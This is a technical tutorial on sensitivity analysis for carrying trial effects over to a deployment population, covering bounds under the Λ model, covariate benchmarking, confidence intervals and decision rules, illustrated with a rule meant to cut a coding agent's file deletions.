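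They describe the bounds as notably tighter for yes-or-no outcomes, where the average width at a Λ of 2 is 0.98. But an effect on such an outcome must lie between −1 and 1, so the interval is still nearly half as wide as the worst-case interval. The corresponding fraction in the simulation with 500 units is less than a fifth, so the bounds for yes-or-no outcomes are less informative relative to the worst case.

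Another experiment compares the Λ that an analyst would need in practice with the actual shift. As the researchers increased the difference in the hidden modifier, the smallest Λ with at least 95% coverage rose from 1.4 to 1.7, while the largest ratio between the two outcome distributions, excluding the most extreme 1% of outcomes, rose from 1.5 to 5.9. The exclusion is necessary because the outcomes follow bell curves whose ratio grows without limit in the tails. An interval can thus contain the true effect even if Λ is far below the actual ratio, because real differences rarely take the worst possible form. The theory doesn't guarantee this, though, and an analyst can't tell from the data whether a particular target is an exception.

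### A gap between the theorem and the algorithm

The theorem behind Asiaee and colleagues' sharp bounds requires the probabilities in the target to sum to one at each covariate value, but their printed algorithm requires this only for each treatment arm as a whole.

Suppose the target consists of two equally large groups, and that under some treatment the outcome occurs in 90% of one group and 10% of the other. With a Λ of 2, the theorem allows at most 95% in the first group and 20% in the second, an average of 57.5%. The algorithm uses only the pooled rate of 50%, and its upper limit is 75%. To reach this limit, it has to give the first group more weight than the second. If it raises the weights of all units with the outcome equally, the groups are weighted 70:30, although the analyst knows that the target is split 50:50.

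The algorithm's interval is valid, because dropping a requirement can only widen an interval, but it isn't always sharp. In this example it runs from 0.25 to 0.75, while the theorem's interval runs from 0.425 to 0.575, less than a third as wide.

The appendix doesn't resolve this. In the proof that the estimates converge to the theorem's bounds, Asiaee and colleagues state without argument that those bounds equal the ones for the pooled arm. Their simulations couldn't have revealed the problem either, because they compare the average width with an "oracle width" obtained by running the same algorithm on a simulated trial of 100,000 units. The ratio of 0.98 shows that 500 units give nearly the same width as 100,000, but it doesn't show that the bounds are as narrow as possible.

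In the main simulation, the theorem implies a width of about 2.44 at a Λ of 2, while the oracle width is 2.82. The algorithm's interval is therefore about 15% too wide. The excess is modest because the measured covariates predict little of the outcome. It would grow with more predictive covariates, which are usually an advantage.

Both calculations give the coding agent the same interval, [−0.259, 0.012]. At a Λ of 1.5, all four deletion rates are below 1/(Λ + 1), or 40%, so the highest possible rate is Λ times the trial rate in each group and overall. The two calculations begin to differ when Λ exceeds about 2.33, because the 30% rate for long tasks without the rule is then above 1/(Λ + 1). With only two task lengths, the developers could avoid the problem by sorting short and long tasks separately. This is harder with many covariates, since each combination may occur only once in the trial.

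### The same problem in studies of confounding

The Λ model adapts the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006 to address the same gap in studies without randomization, where people choose their own treatments. Tan's model limits how much an unmeasured confounder can change the odds that a person gets the treatment. In the Λ model, trial participation takes the place of treatment. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio that Λ limits is also the factor by which knowing a task's outcome would change the odds that the task comes from deployment.

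In *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) trace the idea of limiting an unseen factor to a 1959 study of smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. Some critics had suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield's group calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to account for the whole association.

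Zhao and colleagues showed that the bounds under Tan's model are easy to calculate. As in the later Λ algorithm, the analyst sorts the outcomes and gives the largest weights to one end. Zhao and colleagues also bootstrapped the whole interval, instead of a single estimate, to account for sampling error. Asiaee and colleagues don't yet provide confidence intervals for their bounds.

Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, then proved that the intervals of Zhao and colleagues are almost always too wide, because the weights at their ends imply a distribution of measured covariates that contradicts the data. In one of their examples, a covariate with standard deviation σ predicts the outcome, and confounders can change the odds of treatment by a factor of at most 2. The sharp interval for the mean treated outcome is then ±0.27.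 The older method gives at least ±0.27·√(σ² + 1), which is more than twice as wide when σ is 2. Dorn and Guo warn that an analyst using the wider interval may wrongly conclude that a result is sensitive to confounding.

Dorn and Guo proved that a single constraint can replace the infinitely many that matching every feature of the covariate distribution seems to require. The analyst estimates a particular quantile of the outcome at each covariate value and requires the weights to reproduce that quantile's average. For a limit of 2, this is the quantile with two-thirds of outcomes below it, which is also the threshold in the Λ model when Λ is 2. A similar constraint would probably close the gap in the algorithm of Asiaee and colleagues, who cite Dorn and Guo but don't use their constraint. A poor estimate of the quantile makes Dorn and Guo's interval too wide, not too narrow.

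### Limiting the modifier's distribution and balancing covariates

Some analysts may prefer to think about the modifier itself but can't say how strongly it changes the effect. For this case, Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, limit only how differently the modifier U is distributed:

1/Γ ≤ P(U = u | X = x, S = 0) / P(U = u | X = x, S = 1) ≤ Γ

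The modifier U can have any number of components and affect the outcome in any way. The transport assumption has to hold once U is among the covariates.

If the analyst could see U, the ideal weight of each trial unit would be its usual weight times this ratio. Since U is unseen, the ratio could be anything between 1/Γ and Γ. Nie and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum under constraints, to find the largest and smallest treatment effects that these ratios allow.

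In this basic form, the search allows weights that contradict the target's known covariates. Suppose the treatment works best for young people, and the trial and target have the same age distribution. The largest effect would come from giving young people extra weight, as if the target were younger than it is. Nie and colleagues therefore also require the weights in each arm to reproduce the target's covariate averages.

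When the covariates define a few groups, this balancing supplies the constraint that the Λ algorithm lacks. The example with rates of 90% and 10% shows how much each constraint narrows the interval for the average rate if the limit is 2:

| Constraint on the weights | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the limit itself | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Weights sum to one overall (printed Λ algorithm) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
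| Weights match the share of each group (Λ theorem, or balancing on groups) | 0.425 | 0.575 |

When covariates are continuous, balancing a few averages usually leaves the interval wider than necessary. Dorn and Guo point this out about similar constraints used for confounding. Nie and colleagues replace Γ with ΓM if the model behind the usual weights may also be wrong by a factor of up to M.

They test their method on a California program from the 1980s and 1990s that helped welfare recipients find work. Several counties had run randomized trials, so the researchers could use the Los Angeles trial to predict the effect on earnings in Riverside, and vice versa, and compare each prediction with the local result. Balancing made the intervals noticeably shorter in both directions, and the intervals contained the local estimate once Γ was large enough. This doesn't show which Γ an analyst should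 have chosen beforehand. The simulations are also limited, because the published plots show only one simulated dataset for each of two setups.

Λ, the limit on the outcome ratios, never has to be larger than Γ, the limit on the modifier ratios, because each outcome ratio is an average of modifier ratios. It may be much smaller. In the earlier scenario, deadlines rise from 10% of tasks in the trial to 40% in deployment, a ratio of 4, so Γ has to be at least 4. If deadlines affect deletions only when the agent has the rule, a Λ of 2.5 is enough, because the deletion rate with the rule rises from 4% to 10% on short tasks and from 15% to 21% on long ones.

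The balanced interval is [−0.63, 0.37] at Γ = 4, and the theorem's interval is [−0.49, 0.18] at Λ = 2.5. Both contain the true effect of −0.054, which developers who knew β and Δ could have calculated directly.

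## Choosing a plausible size for the unseen difference

The coding agent's rule reduces deletions in deployment if Λ is 1.2, but it may not if Λ is 1.5. The trial data fit both values equally well, so the conclusion depends on a number the developers have to supply. According to *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024), researchers usually call a result robust if only a large value of the sensitivity parameter would overturn it. But it is hard to know what counts as large.

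The developers can look for evidence in the covariates they measured, in other sites that ran the same trial, and in untreated outcomes from the target.

### Hiding a measured covariate

Benchmarking against measured covariates starts by pretending that one of them is missing:

1. Drop one covariate from the adjustment and keep the rest.
2. Estimate how strongly the dropped covariate predicts the treatment effect and how much it differs between trial and target, given the other covariates.
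3. Work out the error that its omission would cause.
4. Repeat this for every covariate, and for groups of covariates that might go missing together.
5. Compare these errors with the error that would change the decision.

The coding agent has only one measured covariate, task length. Task length has a strength of −0.09 and an imbalance of 0.40, so omitting it would cause an error of 0.036, the same measured bias as in the Andrews and Oster calculation. If an unseen modifier could cause an error of the same size in either direction, the effect in deployment would lie in [−0.150, −0.078]. A modifier would have to cause 3.2 times as much error to cancel the effect.

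The interval misses two scenarios from earlier sections. If 40% of deployment tasks have tight deadlines, the error is 0.060, or 1.7 times the benchmark. If nobody answers the agent's questions on long tasks, the error is 0.090, or 2.5 times the benchmark. Developers record task length because it is easy to record, which is no reason to think it matters more than whether someone is there to answer the agent's questions. The benchmark is more convincing when researchers chose their covariates because earlier studies had found that they change the effect.

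The comparison also depends on the scale. Asiaee and colleagues multiply a covariate's two partial R² values and compare the product with the robustness value. In their example, the product for age is 0.02 and the robustness value is 0.04, so they say an unseen modifier would have to be twice as strong as age. But the error grows with the square root of the product, so the modifier would need to cause only 1.4 times as much error as age. For the coding agent, the product for task length is about 0.0015 and the robustness value is 0.013. On their scale, an unseen modifier would have to be more than eight times as strong as task length, but it would need to cause only about three times as much error.

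Task length looks much more serious on the scale of Λ. If the developers had not recorded it, they would have carried over the trial's overall deletion rates of 6.2% with the rule and 14% without it, instead of 10.6% and 22%. These rates differ by factors of up to 1.71, above the tipping point of 1.44, so a shift as large as the one from task length could cancel the rule's effect. The two benchmarks differ because task length raises both rates, while Λ also allows one rate to rise and the other to fall.

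*Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) recommends setting the limit on the weights to the largest factor by which omitting the covariate would change any unit's weight. Without task length, each long task in the trial would get a weight of 1 instead of 3, so the limit would be 3. With many covariates, a few unusual units determine this maximum, and their weights are the hardest to estimate. The paper also cautions that benchmarking can't rule out omitted confounders.

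### Why an equally strong variable can look weaker

The simplest form of benchmarking uses the partial R² values of a measured covariate directly for the unseen one. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call this informal benchmarking and argue that it can lead to false conclusions even when the analyst is right about how the two variables compare.

Their tutorial, *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking*, demonstrates this with simulated data from a nonrandomized study. A measured variable X and an unmeasured variable Z are independent and influence the treatment and the outcome equally strongly. The treatment has no effect, but an analyst who adjusts only for X estimates an effect of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.09.

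Suppose the analyst correctly believes that Z is exactly as strong as X. X explains a third of the variation in the treatment and, after adjustment for the treatment, a tenth of the variation in the outcome. Using these shares for Z only reduces the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.31. The analyst would conclude that a variable as strong as X can't account for the whole effect, although Z does.

The correct shares for Z are a half and a third. Cinelli and Hazlett give two reasons for the difference. First, the sensitivity parameters are shares of the variation that remains after adjustment for X. Z contributes as much variation to the treatment as X does, but its share is larger because it is measured against a smaller total. Second, the treatment depends on both variables, so among people with the same level of treatment, those with a high X tend to have a low Z, even though the two are unrelated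 in the whole population. Adjusting for the treatment therefore distorts the apparent relationship between X and the outcome.

Their remedy, formal benchmarking, requires the analyst to state how many times as strong as X the unseen variable is, in explaining the treatment and in explaining the outcome. The method then calculates the largest bias consistent with those two multiples. For example, if R² is X's share of the variation in the treatment and k is the multiple, the share for Z is

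k · R² / (1 − R²)

With R² = 1/3 and k = 1, this correctly gives one half. With both multiples set to 1, the method correctly shows that Z could explain the whole estimate.

*Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) reports a similar simulation, in which the observed and unobserved variables were identical in every way. Informal benchmarking drastically underestimated one sensitivity parameter and somewhat underestimated the other. A formal procedure addressed the problem.

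In a randomized trial, treatment doesn't depend on X or Z, so adjusting for the covariate doesn't distort the estimate. But participation in the trial may depend on both, which can make them correlated among participants. The correction for remaining variation is also still necessary. The procedure of Asiaee and colleagues omits it, because it compares a share of the variation before adjustment for the covariate with a threshold that applies after adjustment. For task length the correction is small, raising the share of selection variation from 17% to 20%. It would be much larger for a covariate that explained most of the difference between trial and target.

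Formal methods can also define "equally strong" differently. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) shows that the same multiple always implies a weaker confounder under Huang and Pimentel's method than under the paper's own. In one example, an analyst using Huang and Pimentel's method would wrongly conclude that a confounder comparable to X couldn't explain the effect away.

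Formal benchmarking only makes the comparison with X accurate. The analyst still has to guess the multiple, and no calculation can show that it should be 1 rather than 3. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) describes this step as arguably the most difficult and crucial part of a sensitivity analysis.

### From Omaha to fifteen other job-training sites

Huang adapts formal benchmarking to transported effects and tests it on an American job-training program. Between 1987 and 1989, researchers at 16 sites randomly gave two-thirds of eligible applicants access to the program and recorded their earnings 18 months later. Huang used the 636 women in Omaha, Nebraska, as the trial and the 5,466 women at the other 15 sites as the target. Access raised earnings in Omaha by about $1,110. Weighting on eight covariates, including age, race and previous earnings, gave a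 transported estimate of $1,360, compared with a measured effect of $1,250 at the other sites.

The robustness value, the shared value of R²_w and ρ² that would cancel the estimate, was 0.41. To judge whether that is a lot, Huang dropped each covariate in turn and calculated how strong a similar unseen modifier would have to be, relative to that covariate, to cancel the estimate. This relative strength is the estimate divided by the bias from a modifier as strong as the covariate. In Huang's formula, that bias simplifies to the change in the weighted estimate when the analyst drops the covariate.

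Huang later reran the Omaha example with the senseweight package, and the results appear in the package's tutorial, *Sensitivity analysis for external validity*. They are very different:

| Dropped covariate | Bias in the preprint | Multiple needed to cancel | Bias in the tutorial | Multiple needed to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a woman is Black | −$630 | 2.2 | −$33 | 41 |
| Age | $480 | 2.8 | −$55 | 24 |
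| Previous earnings | $310 | 4.4 | −$115 | 12 |
| High-school diploma | $70 | 18 | $95 | 14 |
| Years of education | $20 | 60 | −$5 | 259 |

In the preprint, Huang concludes that an unseen modifier would have to be substantially stronger than any measured one to cancel the estimate. The tutorial's figures support this conclusion more strongly, but they rank the covariates' importance differently, and the bias for race is 19 times smaller than in the preprint. Both versions give the same estimates of how much the covariates matter for selection, so the discrepancy comes from the covariates' correlation with the individual effects. This discrepancy is a reason to treat the preprint's multiples with caution.

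The program's original evaluation listed motivation as a possible unseen modifier. Huang points out that adjusting for education and previous earnings may already have removed some of the imbalance in motivation. The table can't show whether the part of motivation not captured by those variables matters two or three times as much as age.

The robustness value of 0.41 depends heavily on the upper limit assumed for the variance of individual effects. The tutorial's code sets this limit to the variance of earnings in the treated group minus the variance in the untreated group. Judging from the published standard errors, that limit is valid only if a woman's earnings with and without access to the program have a correlation of at least about 0.97. The package's default limit, the sum of the two variances, is about 33 times as large and would reduce the robustness value to roughly 0.09. The multiples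 in the table compare errors in dollars, so they don't depend on this limit.

The match between $1,360 and $1,250 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The estimate has a standard error of about $1,420, so an error of only $110 is in large part luck. In the published version, Huang instead uses Coosa Valley, Georgia, as the main example. Access raised earnings there by $1,630, and weighting increased the estimate to $2,810, with a standard error of $1,210. Judging from the Omaha figures, the effect at the other 15 sites was roughly $1,200, so weighting moved the estimate in the wrong direction. An analyst who had seen only the Omaha result would trust the adjustment far too much.

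### Predicting one site from the others

With several sites, the analyst can measure such errors directly by leaving out one site, predicting its effect from the rest after adjusting for covariates, and comparing the prediction with the site's own randomized result. Repeating this for every site gives a set of errors that reflect everything the covariates missed, including altered versions of the treatment. Some earlier examples were tests of this kind, such as the prediction from Mumbai that missed the effect in Vadodara by half its size.

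If the target is like another draw from the same pool of sites, the chance that its error exceeds all n recorded errors is roughly 1 in n + 1. That is about 6% with 16 sites and about 17% with 5.

Sampling error makes the recorded errors too large. Suppose the developers had run their trial at five similar customers, with 200 tasks per arm at each. Even if the rule worked equally well for all five, the result for one customer could differ from the average of the other four by up to about 0.065, more than half of the transported effect. The developers would need to subtract this noise before treating the spread as evidence of real differences between customers.

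Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, in *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), ran this kind of test on data from Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project, two projects in which many research groups had independently run the same experiments. The data cover 680 studies at 65 sites, testing 25 hypotheses. For every pair of sites that had tested the same hypothesis, the researchers treated one as the trial and the other as the target, then checked whether a 95% prediction interval contained the target's estimate.

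Intervals that ignored differences between the sites contained the estimate much less than 95% of the time. Neither of the two methods tried for covariate adjustment fixed this, and adjustment often failed to bring the prediction closer to the target's result. The transport assumption therefore failed even among groups trying to run identical experiments.

Jin and colleagues then asked whether the measured differences could predict the size of the unmeasured ones. They defined two quantities without units:

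covariate shift = √(average of (difference in a covariate's mean / its standard deviation)²)

remaining shift = (target estimate − transported estimate) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the units' contributions to the effect estimate, after removing the part that covariates predict. The remaining shift was usually no larger than the covariate shift. This suggests a simple interval for the target's result:

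transported estimate ± covariate shift · s

In most cases these intervals reached 95% coverage. They were also shorter than worst-case bounds, even though the researchers gave the worst-case method an unrealistic advantage by using all the data, including the targets' results, to choose its limit.

Another version uses other experiments from the same two sites. If the remaining shift in those experiments was typically half the covariate shift, the analyst halves the interval's width. With this version, intervals were much shorter and coverage was close to 95%. Developers who had tested several other rules in both the trial and deployment could use those results in the same way.

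The researchers explain the pattern with a model in which many small, independent disturbances make each kind of person a little more or less common at each site. These disturbances affect covariates fully, but they shift outcomes less because outcomes also depend on the treatment, whose distribution the experimenters control. The explanation doesn't apply when somebody has deliberately changed the population in one direction, or when the target population includes kinds of people who weren't in the trial.

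For the coding agent, the share of long tasks differs by 0.40 and has a standard deviation of 0.40 in the trial, so the covariate shift is 1. With s at about 0.6, the interval would run from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, which is too wide to be of much use. The evidence behind the method also comes from research groups following the same protocol, so it may not apply to a gap of a full standard deviation.

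Studied sites may resemble each other more than they resemble the target. If the developers ran their trial with five customers and made sure that somebody answered the agent's questions at all five, the recorded errors wouldn't show what happens when nobody answers. Adding a sixth customer under the same arrangement wouldn't help, so the developers would learn more by including one where nobody answers.

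Analysts can also choose Λ by estimating how much more common each outcome is at one site than at another. These ratios are very noisy when outcomes are rare. Suppose two customers each run 50 short tasks with the rule, and the true deletion rate is 4% at both. The observed rates would differ by a factor of two or more about 63% of the time, counting the cases where only one customer has any deletions. The developers could conclude that Λ should be at least 2 when it is really 1. Jin and colleagues cut their estimated density ratios at the 99th percentile to avoid outliers. This makes the bounds more stable but discards any real differences in the most unusual cases.

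### Comparing untreated outcomes

The developers can also compare their logs with the 22% that the trial's control arm predicts, which requires no other sites. The linear model of Asiaee and colleagues helps to show what the comparison can establish. Let η₀ be the change in the untreated outcome when the unseen modifier rises by one unit, and η₁ the change in the treated outcome. Then

gap in untreated outcomes = η₀ · Δ

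error in the transported effect = (η₁ − η₀) · Δ

A gap of zero could mean that Δ is zero, in which case the effect carries over. It could also mean that η₀ is zero because the modifier matters only under treatment, as in the scenario where the agent's questions go unanswered.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the effect is wrong, either. Suppose the logs show 25% because folders in deployment are messier. If messy folders add three percentage points to the deletion rate with or without the rule, the effect is still −0.114. If they still add three points without the rule but add nothing with it, the effect is −0.144, and if they add six points with it, the effect is −0.084. Developers can use the check to set a range once they can put limits on the ratio of η₁ to η₀. In this example, the rule would lose its benefit only if messy folders raised the deletion rate at least 4.8 times as much with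 the rule as without it.

The developers should compare short and long tasks separately. Deletion rates of 16% on short deployment tasks and 26% on long ones would match the 22% predicted from the trial's rates of 10% and 30%. That prediction has a margin of error of about four percentage points because the control arm has only 200 long tasks, and collecting more logs would not reduce it. The developers also need to count deletions in the logs the same way they did in the trial, because a change in measurement could hide a real difference or create a false one.

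### Setting the range before seeing the result

This evidence leaves room for choice, and people can easily slant their choices once they know the result. A team that wants to keep the rule and has seen a tipping point of 1.44 can argue that 1.3 is a generous limit for Λ, and a critic can argue just as easily for 1.6, without either saying anything false.

The choice of benchmark gives the analyst even more freedom. In Huang's preprint, an unseen modifier would have to be 60 times as strong as years of education to cancel the Omaha estimate, but only 2.2 times as strong as race. Reporting only the first figure would make the result look almost impossible to overturn. Similarly, the developers of the coding agent could report that a modifier must cause three times as much error as task length, and leave out that task length exceeds the tipping point on the scale of Λ.

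The developers can avoid much of this by writing down their choices before they look at the trial's outcomes. The plan should include the sensitivity parameter, the evidence for its range, the covariates for benchmarking, the multiple, and what they will do if the logs don't match the control arm. They can examine the logs and compare the mix of tasks in the trial and deployment beforehand, because neither step reveals the rule's effect.

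Some benchmarks require the trial's outcomes, so the developers can't calculate them in advance, but they can fix the rule for doing so. If they had decided to allow twice the error from omitting the strongest measured covariate, the allowance would be 0.072 and the interval [−0.186, −0.042]. That interval contains the effect with deadlines on 40% of deployment tasks, −0.054, but not the −0.024 that results from unanswered questions. Fixing the multiple in advance stops the developers from choosing it to suit the result, but they still couldn't know from the plan that two was too small.

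## Adding sampling error, reporting the interval and deciding with it

Suppose the developers chose Λ = 1.5 before seeing any results. If the trial's deletion rates were exact, the rule's effect in deployment would lie in [−0.259, 0.012]. But those rates come from only 1,000 tasks per arm, 200 of them long, so both ends of the interval are estimates. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is about 0.032 at the lower end and 0.027 at the upper end.

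### Covering the true effect or the whole set

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. To adapt this to the identified set, we can move each end outward by 1.96 of its own standard errors, which gives [−0.321, 0.065]. Over repeated trials, intervals built this way would contain the whole identified set at least 95% of the time.

The developers, however, care about covering the one true effect, not every value it might have. Imbens and Manski (2004) pointed out in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that a shorter interval is enough for this. Suppose the true effect is at the upper end of the set, 0.012. The lower end is more than eight standard errors away, so in practice the confidence interval can miss the effect only if its upper limit is too low. The reverse holds if the true effect is at the lower end. The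 analyst can therefore allow a 5% chance of error on one side instead of 2.5% on each, and extend each end of the set by 1.645 standard errors, which gives [−0.311, 0.056].

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, notes that a 90% confidence interval for the identified set is a 95% confidence interval for the parameter.

This shortcut fails when the set is narrow. At a Λ of 1 the set is a single point, so the interval can miss on either side, and 1.645 standard errors give only 90% coverage. The shortcut can also produce a narrower interval under a weaker assumption. The ordinary interval under the full transport assumption is 0.099 wide, while the shortcut's interval at a Λ of 1.01 is 0.089 wide.

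Imbens and Manski fix this with a multiplier c that depends on the width of the set:

Φ(c + W/se) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Here W is the estimated width, se is the larger of the two standard errors, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Width of the identified set | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 (a single point) | 1.96 |
| Half a standard error | 1.77 |
| 1 standard error | 1.68 |
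| 2 standard errors | 1.65 |
| 3 or more standard errors | 1.645 |

For the coding agent, the set is already one standard error wide when Λ is about 1.04, so the choice of multiplier matters only to someone who nearly accepts the transport assumption.

### When the two ends can cross

Stoye found that the proof for this interval assumes, without stating it, that the width of the true set can be estimated almost exactly when the set is very narrow. In practice, this condition holds if the estimated upper end can never fall below the estimated lower end. The Λ interval meets this requirement because both ends come from the same deletion rates, multiplied or divided by Λ. Intervals that combine several data sources may not.

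Suppose data from one customer imply that the effect is at least −0.06, while data from another imply that it is at most −0.12, each with a standard error of 0.02. No effect satisfies both bounds. But if the developers lower the first bound and raise the second by 1.645 standard errors, they get the interval [−0.093, −0.087], which looks very precise but is narrow only because the assumptions contradict each other.

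In *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, Stoye (2020) proposes a remedy for this problem, which had come up in a real experiment. If the two estimates have independent errors, the analyst also averages them, giving more weight to the more precise one, and puts an ordinary 95% interval around the average. The final interval runs from the lowest value in the two intervals to the highest. For the two customers it is [−0.118, −0.062], about ten times as wide as before. Stoye acknowledges that it may be unclear what such an interval estimates when the assumptions are false, so the developers would do better to find out which assumption is wrong.

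### The bootstrap and a cruder method

With two task lengths, the standard errors are easy to calculate. With many covariates and estimated weights, the formulas become unwieldy. The bootstrap of Zhao and colleagues avoids them:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement.
2. Estimate the weights again in the new sample.
3. Calculate both ends of the sensitivity interval.
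4. Repeat this many times, then take the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends and the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this interval covers the whole identified set at least 95% of the time under Tan's model of confounding. They advise analysts to report it with the interval computed before adding sampling error, so that readers can see how much each kind of uncertainty contributes. Asiaee and colleagues suggest the bootstrap for their Λ bounds but leave the proof to later work.

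A 90% bootstrap interval for the set should cover the true effect about 95% of the time if the effect is at one end of the set. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) reports the same pattern in two simulations of a different sensitivity model, where 90% intervals covered the set about 90% of the time and the true value about 95%.

The bootstrap can also include uncertainty about the mix of tasks in deployment, which the intervals above treat as known. Including it hardly changes the interval here. Even if the developers had estimated the mix from only 200 deployment tasks, the interval at a Λ of 1.5 would be [−0.313, 0.056] instead of [−0.311, 0.056].

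A cruder method is to calculate the ordinary confidence interval for the transported effect and extend it at both ends by the largest possible bias. Asiaee and colleagues call this "inflate then report" in their paper on omitted variables. With limits of 0.20 on β and 0.30 on Δ, the bias is at most 0.06, so the ordinary interval of [−0.163, −0.065] becomes [−0.223, −0.005].

This interval is wider than necessary. *Introducing the b-value* (2026) explains that the bias is a single unknown number, so it shifts the estimate in only one direction. *Bias-Aware Inference in Regularized Regression Models* (2020) therefore replaces 1.96 with a multiplier that allows for the largest shift. For the coding agent, this gives [−0.215, −0.013], which is about 7% narrower. According to *Bias-robust causal inference for panel data* (2026), the reduction in width peaks at 8% to 11% when the bias limit is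 about one standard error. It disappears as the bias limit grows.

Widening the ordinary interval is safe when the analyst has fixed the bias limit in advance, but not when the limit depends on estimated rates, as it does with Λ. At the lower end of the Λ interval, the deletion rate without the rule is 1.5 times its estimate, so its sampling error is also 1.5 times as large, and the ordinary interval doesn't include this extra error. If the true effect were at the lower end, the widened interval would cover it 94% of the time at a Λ of 1.5 and 89% at a Λ of 2.

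Sampling error also lowers the tipping point. The identified set first includes zero at a Λ of 1.44, but the 95% interval first includes it at about 1.26. A larger trial would raise the second figure toward 1.44, but even unlimited trial data would narrow the interval at a Λ of 1.5 by only about a quarter.

### What to report

Readers need enough information to replace the developers' assumptions with their own. A report on the coding agent could give:

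- the target: tasks that customers give the agent, 40% of them short and 60% long
- the transported effect: −0.114, with a 95% interval from −0.163 to −0.065 if the transport assumption holds
- the weaker assumption: outcome probabilities differ between the trial and deployment by a factor of at most Λ
- the 95% interval at more than one value: [−0.220, −0.015] at a Λ of 1.2 and [−0.311, 0.056] at 1.5
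- the tipping point: 1.44, or 1.26 with sampling error, if the rates with and without the rule can move in opposite directions
- the evidence for the range: leaving out task length alone would change the estimated deletion rates by a factor of up to 1.71, so the developers can't dismiss a Λ of 1.5

Asiaee and colleagues also recommend plotting the interval against Λ, so that readers don't have to rely on the values the authors picked. In their omitted-variable paper, they recommend a second tipping point for the smallest effect that would matter in practice. If the agent's questions burden customers as much as 0.05 deletions per task would, the rule is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 0.05 deletions per task. The tipping point for that threshold is 1.22.

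The table below compares each method's results for the example. The 95% intervals account for the trial's sampling error but treat the mix of tasks and the logged deletion rate as known.

| Method and assumed values | Before sampling error | 95% interval | What would cancel the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport assumption | −0.114 | [−0.163, −0.065] | Not applicable |
| No assumption | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | Includes zero |
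| Logged rate of 22% without the rule | [−0.22, 0.78] | [−0.22, 0.78] | Includes zero |
| Logs and monotone response | [−0.22, 0] | [−0.22, 0] | Includes zero |
| Logs, monotone response and monotone selection | [−0.114, 0] | [−0.139, 0] | Includes zero |
| Transport assumption for 90% of tasks, nothing for the rest | [−0.203, −0.003] | [−0.240, 0.035] | 10.2% of tasks uncovered |
| Deletion rates differ by at most 3 points | [−0.174, −0.054] | [−0.215, −0.013] | 5.7 points |
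| Time pressure on an unknown share of tasks | [−0.134, 0.066] | about [−0.18, 0.16] | 67% of tasks |
| β up to 0.20 and Δ up to 0.30 | [−0.174, −0.054] | [−0.215, −0.013] | βΔ of 0.114 |
| Partial R² of 5% for effects and selection | [−0.164, −0.064] | [−0.206, −0.022] | 11% of each |
| Huang's R²_w and ρ² at 10% | [−0.161, −0.067] | [−0.202, −0.026] | 23% of each |
| Andrews and Oster's Ψ from 1 to 2 | [−0.150, −0.114] | [−0.220, −0.071] | Ψ of −2.2 |
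| Tilt that changes the odds by up to 1.2 | [−0.160, −0.068] | [−0.202, −0.026] | Factor of 1.57 |
| Λ of 1.5 | [−0.259, 0.012] | [−0.311, 0.056] | Λ of 1.44 |
| Λ of 1.5 with logs | [−0.149, −0.061] | [−0.166, −0.023] | Λ of 2.08 |

The assumed values are only illustrations, so the interval widths don't show which method is best. An odds factor of 1.2 gives a narrower interval than a Λ of 1.5, but that doesn't make it more or less plausible.

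Before sampling error is added, eight of the intervals exclude zero. Seven of them also exclude −0.024, the effect if nobody answers the agent's questions on long tasks. In that scenario, developers who chose any of the seven would miss the true effect even if they did every calculation correctly.

A reader should therefore be suspicious of a report that gives a tipping point without a benchmark, since a value of 1.44 means little by itself. A reader should also be suspicious of a range that stops just short of the tipping point, especially if the authors didn't specify it in advance. The report should state whether both rates can vary, because the tipping point is 1.44 in one case and 2.08 in the other.

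Some funders already require sensitivity analyses. Zhao and colleagues cite the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an American funder of medical research, whose standards require one for missing data. Researchers could still meet such a requirement by reporting a range chosen to make their results look good.

### Three ways to decide

The developers have to decide whether to keep the rule or drop it. The gain from keeping it is the number of deletions it prevents per task, minus its drawbacks measured in the same units. At a Λ of 1.5, the gain lies between L = −0.012 and U = 0.259 if the rule has no drawbacks. If the drawbacks amount to 0.05, the gain lies between −0.062 and 0.209.

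The decision is easy if the gain is positive throughout the range, as it is at a Λ of 1.2, even with the cost included. When the range includes zero, either option could be better. Manski describes three criteria for such cases.

The maximin criterion picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. At a Λ of 1.5, the agent deletes files on at most 15.9% of deployment tasks with the rule and at most 33% without it. Adding a 5-point penalty for using the rule still leaves it with the lower worst case, so the developers keep it.

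Maximin can be extremely cautious when one option is well understood. Suppose developers know from logs that the deletion rate is exactly 22% without the rule, and they allow a Λ of 2.2 for the rate with it. The rate with the rule could then be anywhere from 4.8% to 23.3%. Because 23.3% is worse than 22%, developers using maximin would drop the rule, giving up a possible 17-point reduction in the deletion rate to avoid a possible 1.3-point increase.

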